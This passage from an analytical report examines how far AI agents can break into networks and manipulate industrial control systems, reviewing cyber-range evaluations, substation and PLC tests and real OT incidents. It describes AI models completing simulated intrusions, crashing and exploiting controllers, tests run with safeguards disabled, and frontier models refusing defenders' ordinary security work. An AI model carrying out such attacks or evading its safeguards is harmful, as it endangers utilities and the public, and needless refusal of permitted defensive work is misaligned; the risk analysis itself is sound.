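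Victims' ability to recover also limits attackers. Maschmeyer counts the time victims take to undo an attack as part of the attacker's control, and in both Ukrainian blackouts crews restored power by running the equipment by hand. They could have done the same against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the substations. Such an attacker could have aimed for damage that manual operation can't fix, as Sandworm tried to in 2016, or chosen a process that nobody can run by hand, but either option makes the attack harder to design.

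So AI would probably ease the trilemma but not remove it. An attack that once took years might take weeks, a large change for anyone relying on the old timetable. An AI that tried to go even faster, or to hit hundreds of targets at once, would presumably still lose some control.

### Knowing the machinery in 2026

Recent attacks vary widely in how well the intruders understood their targets. *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), by the Russian security company Kaspersky's ICS CERT, found that attacks on industrial control systems were becoming more frequent, but described many of the attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* counts roughly forty incidents in the review, mostly ordinary phishing, spying and ransomware. It argues that the few that reached machinery differ mainly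 in whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. This distinction is Help Net Security's own, though Kaspersky's comments on the individual cases fit it.

The best example is an attack on an Israeli food producer. According to Profero, the security firm that handled the response, a group calling itself Cyber Isnaad Front took over the controllers of the company's carbon dioxide refrigeration system and changed the credentials on the central controller to lock the operators out. Profero considers the group an Iranian state operation. The intruders destroyed the compressors, which are built to handle gas, by getting liquid carbon dioxide into them. Engineers could find only replacements of a different type, so they had to rework much of the system and refill it, which took most of a week. Profero also describes milder interference with refrigeration controls, where the intruders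 shifted operating values together with the alarm limits that should have caught the change, which would have spoiled stock if nobody had noticed.

Kaspersky was struck by how well the attackers understood refrigeration, including the weak points in its safety functions. Help Net Security concludes that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but that knowledge of which system state would ruin a compressor was scarce.

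ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, was built without expertise in how those plants work. The security vendor Darktrace found that the program's check for whether it is running in Israel is faulty, so it deletes itself. Its developers meant it to raise chlorine levels and water pressure, but the function for this only adds a block of text to a configuration file, and support for the industrial protocols is incomplete. The program does contain code to copy itself to USB drives. Kaspersky suspects that researchers caught an early version, so the faults may reflect carelessness and unfinished work rather than inability.

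The most expert attack uncovered in the quarter was fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that corrupted engineering simulations. SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, discovered it. Symantec's analysts found that it altered results only when a simulated explosion compressed material to densities typical of a nuclear weapon. Although it attacked calculations rather than machines, its makers plainly understood weapon physics. Public cases probably make attackers as a whole look less knowledgeable than they are, because clumsy attacks are easy to find and an expert one can stay hidden for two decades, as fast16 did.

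### How long the barrier could last

Knowledge of the plant limits attackers only while it is hard to get, as Langner argued in 2013 in the same study that shows how much Stuxnet's makers had to know. He rejected the conclusion that only states could carry out such attacks. Natanz was a secret plant with an unusual design, whereas power stations, substations and chemical plants mostly use standard products from a handful of suppliers, often in similar or identical configurations. An engineer who knows one power station can apply most of that knowledge to the next. Langner expected attackers to recruit control engineers, who tend to earn modest pay for unpleasant shifts. He also expected programmers to package the methods into tools that less skilled people could use.

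Much of the work on Stuxnet was also optional. Langner estimates that well over half of the development effort went into hiding the attack. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed once the damage begins, or who wants credit for it, can skip that work. Langner also expected attackers to give up sophistication and reliability to hit more targets. Losing one substation hardly matters to a grid, but a simultaneous attack on several could start a cascading failure.

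More than a decade later, the wave of copycats he expected has not really arrived. He had admitted that he couldn't say why America's adversaries hadn't already tried, and a lack of motive would explain their restraint about as well as a lack of knowledge. But the refrigeration attack does fit his argument. Thousands of technicians know why liquid mustn't enter a compressor. The attackers must also have learned something about that particular site, but they needed far less intelligence gathering than Stuxnet required.

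Human attackers also appear to be studying the plants they target. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* describes groups that have moved from broad scanning to tracing how commands travel through a plant and affect its equipment. SANS and Dragos both sell products or training to defenders, and the summary infers intent from behaviour that hadn't yet caused any disruption. US agencies reported that a group they believe is affiliated with Iran had been connecting to exposed controllers since at least March 2026. The group altered what operators saw on their screens and copied the controllers' project files, which add to an attacker's knowledge even if nothing breaks.

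AI could speed up this kind of learning. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, AI agents had to work out much of what they needed during the run. Kaspersky expects AI eventually to close the gap between today's ordinary attackers and the experts of the past. It reasons that industrial firms increasingly bring their engineering problems to public models, which accumulate expertise that attackers will one day use. Kaspersky gives no measurements to support this forecast. General engineering knowledge would presumably spread this way more easily than the quirks of a single site.

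Crude attacks need far less knowledge of the plant. In 2023 hacktivists shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, as part of a campaign that Secureworks judges opportunistic in *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) describes a student in Taiwan who stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by imitating an alarm signal with radio equipment, some of which he had bought online. The railway had apparently not changed its radio parameters in 19 years. The overview also mentions a cyberattack in Køge, Denmark, that ended with a burst water main.

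Some attackers stop production without touching a controller. According to the SANS Institute, many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025 hit the servers and login systems that plants depend on. When intruders got into the office network of Mackay Sugar in Australia in June 2026, the company stopped milling and cane haulage, and it took about two weeks to get all three mills running again. That is far longer than either Ukrainian blackout lasted, and there is no sign that the intruders knew anything about sugar milling.

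Other crude attacks achieved little. Intruders who altered the displayed fuel levels at American petrol stations did no physical damage, and when ransomware hit the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, staff ran it manually for about 16 hours and the water stayed safe. The worst outcomes also depend on the target. Kaspersky ICS CERT says the usual victims are small utilities with little money for security. However, the larger attack on Poland's energy sector in December 2025 also reached industrial equipment, and CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* calls it a significant escalation.

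The knowledge barrier therefore limits the leverage attackers can gain from sustained control of infrastructure much more than the leverage they can gain from brief disruption. An AI that wanted only to cause trouble at many poorly defended sites could already do so with little process knowledge. Of the attackers described here, the ones at the Israeli food producer came closest to sustained control when they locked the operators out of the central controller. But they had already wrecked the compressors, so they had no working plant to control, and engineers rebuilt the plant within about a week.

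## Whether AI agents can break in and reach the control network

The claim that a capable AI would not need an operator's permission depends first on whether it could get access. The AI would need a foothold, usually in the office network, and would then have to cross into the control network. Most tests of AI hackers cover the stage between those two steps, in which the agent starts inside an office network and tries to take it over. By December 2026, the best agents could do this reliably in simulations. There is less evidence on how they would get the foothold, and very little on how they would cross into the control network.

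### The first completed attacks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and has to work out how to carry out the rest of the attack on its own.

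Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that point, so a higher limit would probably have improved its score.

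The same model, Mythos Preview, failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes operational technology. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step industrial attack. The model got stuck on the IT sections, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can handle industrial equipment. But in April, fairly ordinary IT obstacles were enough to keep the best model from reaching that equipment.

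In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

A model that succeeds 45% of the time would quite often score 3 in one batch of ten attempts and 6 in the next, so luck could explain much of the improvement on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result is more important because no model had finished that range before.

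Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. Their builders had included weaknesses for the agent to find, nobody was defending them, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. In April AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. That is a limited claim about companies in general, but many small utilities probably have such networks.

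### How fast the ability is growing

AISI tracks progress by a model's time horizon, the length of hacking task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Length here means how long the task would take a human expert. Each task is separate, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one program. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

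In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the earlier rate the horizon would grow a little under threefold in a year, compared with nearly sixfold at the revised rate. The revised estimate comes from a small number of models, but AISI found that leaving out any one of them only moved it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI on software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

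To calculate a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, the institute needs tasks long enough for the model to fail some of them. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once the institute lifted its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. These models' horizons are therefore near or beyond the end of the scale, and the institute can't say how far. It keeps the token limit low so that it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

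Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, denies that there was a sudden jump and says the gains are in line with long-term trends. It cites an accurate forecast of scores on a test of general software engineering, which doesn't show whether hacking ability jumped. The dispute makes little difference to a water utility, because on either view attackers' abilities will multiply many times over during the working life of a controller.

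### A range with no planted route

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports results from a much harder range. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a company doing commercial research, not a power station. Its builders did not deliberately include a way in. They spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's NCSC helped review the design.

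*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for managing accounts. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the computers. The agents' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research section.

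GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models relied partly on original research, forming hypotheses about how the defences behaved, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its ranges before.

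Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of around 75%, but that would still be very high for a network that follows much of the standard advice. The test's other limits matter more. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the intrusion. The institute had also switched off a built-in Windows defence that didn't work well with its simulation, and the machines lacked security fixes released from September 2026 onwards. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in mid-November, so the software was at least two months out of date. Many control rooms run software that is further behind than that.

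A mistake in the setup also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the agents had no login credentials but effectively started with an attacker's foothold. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can break in from outside. In the next version, the institute plans to test attacks from outside separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

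Other features made the test harder for the models, which had no internet access and worked without human help. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or an experienced person steering the agent could improve on them. The network's small size gives an agent less to search but also fewer ways in. The range lacks the cloud services found in most modern offices, but this may matter less for a control network, which often runs on machines at the site.

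The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. It says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users seeking fuller access. Vetting and filters can stop criminals from using the model through OpenAI's service, but not from using a copy running elsewhere. Any reluctance OpenAI had trained into the model might remain in that copy.

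### New flaws in real software

A simulated network made of real products is still a simulation, so it helps to look at how well AI finds flaws in the software that organisations use. An attacker needs to discover a flaw and then develop an exploit, a way of using it. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a clear improvement in exploit development, but was unsure how much discovery had improved.

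The main evidence for a leap in AI's ability to find vulnerabilities is a spike in reported flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so that they could secure their own products. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the companies were searching much harder than before. With the same funding, older models might have found many of these flaws.

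Results from curl, a heavily audited code library, support the more cautious reading. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This could mean that Mythos Preview was no better at finding flaws than its predecessors, or that curl had few left to find. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

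Models released since then have found new flaws in testing. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It discovered and exploited previously unknown flaws, including some in a widely deployed database system. However, it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems somewhat at odds with Zero Energy, where the same model won every completed run against a network that AISI considers hardened. One possible explanation is that an attacker can combine small weaknesses in many ways across a network, while a single well-built product may offer no such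 combinations.

By November the effects on software makers were plain. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, though experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses involved were new. Most attackers evidently don't need new flaws because they still have plenty of old ones to exploit, and these are especially common in industrial plants.

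### Who can get hold of these models

An operator's exposure depends on how many attackers have such a model and how good the best one is. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it, so its developer can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

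The estimate is based mainly on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. It matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on separate hacking tasks, but got only as far as Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older, on The Last Ones. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it uses few ranges, and it doesn't know whether open models will reproduce the jump that came with Mythos Preview. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model equal to April's Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026, and one equal to GPT-6.2 Astra would follow between March and June 2027.

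Open models are also cheap. At list prices, a full attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro is a weaker model, but about seventy attempts with it cost as much as one with Opus 4.6. That suits an attacker who wants to try many poorly defended sites and doesn't mind failing at most of them.

The person directing an AI agent also needs less skill than before. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused a set of hacking challenges that RAND, a US research organisation, had given to volunteers. With eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, the volunteers almost never solved the harder challenges. An agent running on models available to the public in April 2026 solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from instructions that contained no meaningful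 knowledge of hacking. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon.

### What changes when someone fights back

The biggest omission from AISI's tests is an active defender, and one experiment suggests that having one greatly reduces an attacker's success. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first ran an AI attacker against a series of undefended ranges, where its success rate was between 41% and 100%. They then added AI agents that tightened security settings, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. The attacker's success rate fell to between 0% and 55%.

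The results varied considerably between networks. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On an enterprise network, the defender reduced the number of machines taken by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its former speed. A smaller defending model spotted the attacker on that network ten times faster than the leading model had, but it failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as it had with no defender.

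This experiment is limited evidence because its authors work for a firm that sells AI security tools and a company that supplies cyber ranges. It dates from April 2026, well before the Astra models, so it doesn't show how defenders would fare against the best current attackers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that attackers and defenders use the same underlying models and should improve together. That seems plausible where both sides can use the newest model, but many small utilities have no one to set it up.

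The defenders also had broad powers. In one arrangement an agent ran on every machine, and in another a single agent had full administrative access to all of them. An office might tolerate this, but on a control network, an agent that changes settings or restarts machines whenever it suspects an attack could itself stop the plant. Such an agent would also be a form of sanctioned integration, so an operator who refuses all integration could use this defence only in the office.

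Current models may be relatively weak at evading detection. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though Astra was better at almost everything else. These tests were only part of a set of 22 challenges, so the result is weak evidence at most.

Attackers only need to evade detection if defenders are watching for them. In August 2026 CISA published the results of simultaneous exercises in which its human testers attacked two critical infrastructure organisations, a government services body and a water and wastewater operator. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. That team disconnected infected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes.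 One never did* (2026). At the other organisation, real alerts were buried among thousands of false ones, and the testers read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed.

The testers took over the Windows network at both organisations and reached the systems each had named as most sensitive. At the government body, they got their first foothold through default passwords and a phishing email, which takes far less skill than the Astra models showed. An AI that can break into Zero Energy could presumably also try default passwords, so the missing evidence about footholds may not matter much for targets like these.

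### From the office to the plant

An attacker who takes over the office network must still get from there into the control network, and most measurements of AI models' offensive ability stop before that step. *The Offensive Frontier*, an August 2026 report by Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that sells cyber services to the US government, is typical. It introduced a "Cyber Weapon Index" that ranks AI models by offensive ability, and found that a leading model could carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. The last of those stages is typically control of the domain, the system that manages accounts and machines across an organisation. That is close to the worst case for a bank, but at a refinery with a well-separated control network, the attacker may still control only the office network.

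Cooling Tower is the most direct evidence of an AI getting through IT systems to industrial ones, but it is a small range with a planted route. Zero Energy offers a partial comparison because its research section had its own accounts and administrators, much as a well-run control network does. The Astra models still took control of that section, but the setup mistake made protected parts of the network too easy to reach. This weakens the result as evidence that an AI can break into a separately administered network.

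The strength of a plant's network separation depends on what enforces it. Firewalls, access rules and the intermediary machine that relays a vendor's session are all software and settings that can contain flaws or mistakes, and AI agents are getting very good at finding both. Where the office and plant share passwords, an intruder may not need a flaw at all. These barriers still slow an attacker down and give people a chance to notice the intrusion, but a utility should expect them to protect it less each year unless it keeps improving them.

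A one-way gateway, or data diode, is different because no attacker, however skilled, can send a command through it from the office to the plant. The same is true of an unplugged cable. The AI models of 2030 will be no more able than today's to use a path that an operator has physically removed.

A gateway blocks only the link it sits on. A plant may have a diode on its main connection and also a forgotten modem that a vendor installed years ago. Malware can also get in on laptops and memory sticks that people carry inside. Many operators can't use a diode on their most important links, because a control centre that adjusts dozens of unstaffed pumping stations has to send commands to them. An operator can sometimes connect a vendor's line only during service visits, so that the path is open for a few hours a year instead of all the time.

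A diode also doesn't protect the office network, and an attack on that network alone can stop production, as it did at Mackay Sugar. An intruder there can still study the sensor readings the diode lets out, but can't send commands back through the diode.

### Patching and the defenders' own AI

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Exposing less is good advice for a plant because it removes paths an attacker could use. But plants mostly can't patch within hours when a fix has to wait for a planned outage.

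Faster attacks may nevertheless weaken the office's defences more than the plant's. Suppose that the office installs fixes once a month and the plant once a year, and that attackers take 30 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack. The office always patches in time, while the plant is exposed to an average flaw for about 154 days. If AI cuts the attackers' 30 days to one, the office's exposure rises from zero to about 14 days per flaw, and the plant's rises to about 182. The plant's equipment never depended on prompt patching. It relied on the office and the border to keep attackers out, and faster attacks weaken those defences most.

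AI helps defenders by finding flaws before attackers do, and software makers are now fixing them at record rates. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also given vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, partly because ordinary models kept refusing to help them. But a fix protects only those who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. If a plant patches only once a year, a surge in newly announced flaws could raise its risk of attack before the fixes lower it.

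Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, has argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The contrast is probably sharpest in industrial plants, where an attacker's agent can fail and try again, whereas an operator has to worry about what a defending agent might break. The NCSC's chief has forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place (NCSC, 2026, *Cyber chief*). Many of those weaknesses will still be there in two years because the equipment that contains them will be only partway through its working life.

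## Whether AI agents can understand industrial networks and devices

An AI that reaches a control network still has to find the industrial equipment, work out what it does and plan how to use it. People who think break-ins make an operator's permission irrelevant expect an AI to learn all this from documents or from the plant itself. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support this expectation where the knowledge is public. Models have good knowledge of the industry's standards, and some can plan an attack competently when they have information about the target. They have had much more trouble with the unpublished inner workings of controllers, and a mistake on real hardware can destroy the device they are trying to control.

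### Reading files and recordings

In October 2025, an AI agent called CAI entered a 48-hour industrial security contest run by Dragos. More than 1,000 teams competed to solve 34 challenges. CAI held first place between the seventh and eighth hours and solved 32 of the challenges. Its makers stopped it after 24 hours, and it finished sixth.

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, describe this as evidence that an agent can match expert human teams in the early phase of an incident. They built the agent, CAI, and people helped it by fetching the challenges, submitting the answers and sometimes guiding it. It also used every available hint.

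The challenges mostly involved examining evidence, such as suspicious programs, computer logs and recordings of network traffic. Some were easy, including four trivia questions and one that CAI solved by searching a file for readable text. CAI failed two challenges. No team solved one of them, and only the top three teams solved the other, which was in the hardware category. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that contest puzzles have known solutions and that failure has no real consequences. The result is more than a year old, so it is now useful mainly as evidence of how early agents became good at this kind of analysis.

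A more systematic test comes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a German university with no security product to promote. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks about digital substations, where the devices that protect and switch power lines communicate over a network. In 30 tasks, the model had to read configuration files, which describe a substation's layout and equipment. Another 30 involved recorded network traffic, and 21 involved operating simulated devices.

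GPT-5.1, the strongest of the five, scored 95.7% on the configuration files and 85.0% on the recorded traffic with only general-purpose tools. It could tell from a file which devices a substation contained, their voltages, and which ones provided protection. An engineer needs training to do this, but the file formats follow a published standard, which the models had evidently learned. So an intruder who copies such files from an office network could probably have an AI explain them within minutes.

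### Operating live devices

The same model's score fell to 60.1% when it had to operate the simulated devices, and the score of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, fell to 25.5%. The models could usually discover what a device contained, but they often failed to change its state. For example, they would try to change a read-only value. Keppler and colleagues note that office software tends to return detailed error messages, whereas industrial equipment may return only a numerical code, which the agents often misread.

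They then gave the models a set of tools that handle the details of the industrial protocols. GPT-5.1's score on the live tasks rose to 98.1% and Qwen3.5's to 82.4%. The models already had enough knowledge of substations but lacked a reliable way to apply it over several steps. This obstacle looks fairly weak, because a person has to write such tools only once, and newer models can write their own. The tools also narrowed the gap between the two models from about 35 percentage points to about 16, so an attacker with good tools may not need the best model.

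The simulated devices ran real protocol software but controlled no electricity. A model succeeded if a program recorded that, for example, a circuit breaker had changed position. Tests that measure changes in a physical process, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, are stricter.

Later models seem to handle live equipment better. Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells cyber services, tested AI agents in an isolated industrial lab. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios on systems new to them, and adapted when blocked. Starting from a compromised point on the network's perimeter, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

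Sandworm spent months inside the Ukrainian power companies before it cut the power in 2015. Comparing those months with the agent's time in Booz Allen's lab exaggerates the change, since a lab has no shift workers who might notice an intruder. But even if the crossing took an agent a hundred times as long in a working plant, it would take little more than a day.

Finding industrial devices was already easy before AI agents could do it. Cato Networks, a network security company, counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read values from industrial devices between September and November 2025, according to Help Net Security. The requests targeted 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to change a value came from a single machine. Ordinary scripts can evidently collect readings on a large scale, but somebody still has to work out which devices matter and why.

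AI models can do some of that interpretation. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in which Claude identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target for an attacker who had been looking for data to steal. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin says agents can also conduct reconnaissance without necessarily setting off alerts. That is plausible when the agent only reads files and listens to traffic, but less so when it sends commands to find out what a device does, because old equipment may react badly.

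### Plans that nobody carried out

After learning about a network, an attacker must turn that knowledge into a plan. Frenos, an industrial security company, tested how well ten models, which it did not name, could plan attacks against industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the study comprised nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan.

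Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the strongest American open-weight model in 5.2%.

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, and chance would rarely move a score by more than about six percentage points. Chance therefore doesn't explain the gap between 90% and 32%, but it may explain the foreign open-weight model's lead over the best of those three frontier models.

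It is odd that models with a reputation for being advanced did so badly, but they may have refused some of the work. During the Dragos contest, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Code refused to analyse malware that their own agent examined. If refusals also explain the low scores in the Frenos study, those scores reflect the models' safeguards more than their knowledge, and an attacker who got around the safeguards would get better plans. Without the models' names, outsiders can't check this or tell whether the three best planners are publicly available.

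Frenos gave the models information about the potential targets, so it tested planning after reconnaissance was done. An intruder would have to steal that information or piece it together, while an AI that an operator had allowed to read network diagrams and equipment lists would already have much of it. The 90% figure therefore applies most directly to an AI with the lowest degree of sanctioned integration, or to an intruder who has already taken the engineering files. Refusing to share such data makes an AI do more work before planning, though perhaps not much more if the files are stored on the office network.

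An attack plan that looks sound can also fail when it is carried out, because an engineer has replaced a device since the diagrams were drawn or because of a small technical misunderstanding like the one that spoiled part of Sandworm's 2016 attack.

Generating several plans would help an attacker only if the attacker could tell a good plan from a bad one. A model that succeeds 36.2% of the time has about an 89% chance of producing at least one good plan in five independent attempts, but all five may fail if the model misunderstands a particular type of plant. An expert might recognize a good plan. An attacker with no industrial experience might have to try the plans on the plant, and Sabin points out that even an unsuccessful attempt could disrupt operations there.

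On the other hand, Harry Thomas of Frenos said the researchers had used a relatively simple setup to guide the models, and that a more capable one could have improved the results. The experience with the substation tools suggests he is right. He also thinks an AI inside an industrial network could map it without the time pressure that human hackers face, so it would have time to correct its plan before acting.

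### Rebuilding an attack from a description

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, had an AI carry out the attack as well. In summer 2025 they used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a detailed model of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* presents the work as a way to help defenders, who rebuild past attacks to test whether their protections would stop them.

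The researchers' system, ALOHA, turns a written description of an attack into a series of actions. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that ALOHA dealt with an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours. The laboratory estimates that people would typically need weeks, but no one timed them on the same job.

Some of the speed comes from work that people had done beforehand. A person described the attack, and the researchers had built tools for common actions. Claude showed some initiative when one of these tools, meant to get past a Windows safeguard, failed during a run. It switched to another known method and reached the objective. This skill is useful in a control network because operator screens and engineering workstations often run Windows, but it comes from hacking ordinary office networks and required no understanding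 of water treatment.

The system can also work from a flawed description. In SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Kristopher Willis, one of the researchers, described a ransomware gang's leaked manual, 30 or 40 pages long, whose English translation contained wrong commands. Willis said that a few years ago a person took 20 to 30 days to reconstruct the methods and make sure they worked, and that ALOHA does this in about an hour.

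For the knowledge premise, this is good evidence that AI makes known attacks easy to repeat. A system that builds an attack from plain English is also close to the packaged tools that Langner predicted. It should work best against plants that resemble the original victim. The laboratory says an important next step is to have people test ALOHA on different types of systems, so the result from one model of a water plant may not carry over to a refinery. An attack like Stuxnet, which depended on details specific to Natanz, would be useless almost anywhere else, even if an AI rebuilt it exactly.

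Defenders benefit too, because they can rerun an attack after each change to their protections to see whether it still works. But they have to do this on a copy of the system, and a small utility is unlikely to own one.

### A controller without published internals

Much less public information exists about the internal software of a particular PLC. In September 2026 Forescout, which sells security products for industrial networks, reported an attempt to have Claude adapt its researchers' working exploit for one PLC model to a similar model from the same manufacturer. Jones (2026) notes in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that water utilities, among others, use such controllers.

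Claude had advantages that a real attacker might lack: the earlier exploit as a guide, a copy of the new controller's internal software, and a physical unit on which to test its attempts. It did not have the software's human-readable source code or the tool that engineers would use to watch the device's memory as a program runs, so it had to infer what was happening inside the PLC from how the PLC behaved.

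Claude succeeded, but a researcher had to steer it extensively. One early session produced an exploit that did not work. Claude then crashed the controller, which is much easier than making it run an attacker's instructions. Claude also spent a long time on false leads and unrelated code. The researcher switched to a more capable version of Claude, pointed it to the relevant part of the software, and told it to ask for help when it was unsure.

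The final stage of development took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in AI usage. These figures exclude the earlier stages and the researcher's time. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

Victor Wieczorek has remarked that "$3 and three minutes" with a language model makes it worthwhile to study a rare system. Here, the final stage alone cost nearly 180 times as much, even though the controller was closely related to one that the company had already exploited. Both figures are probably accurate, but they describe different tasks, and learning what a device is for takes much less work than making it run foreign code. Anyone who uses the $3 figure to estimate the cost of an exploit will overstate what AI can do.

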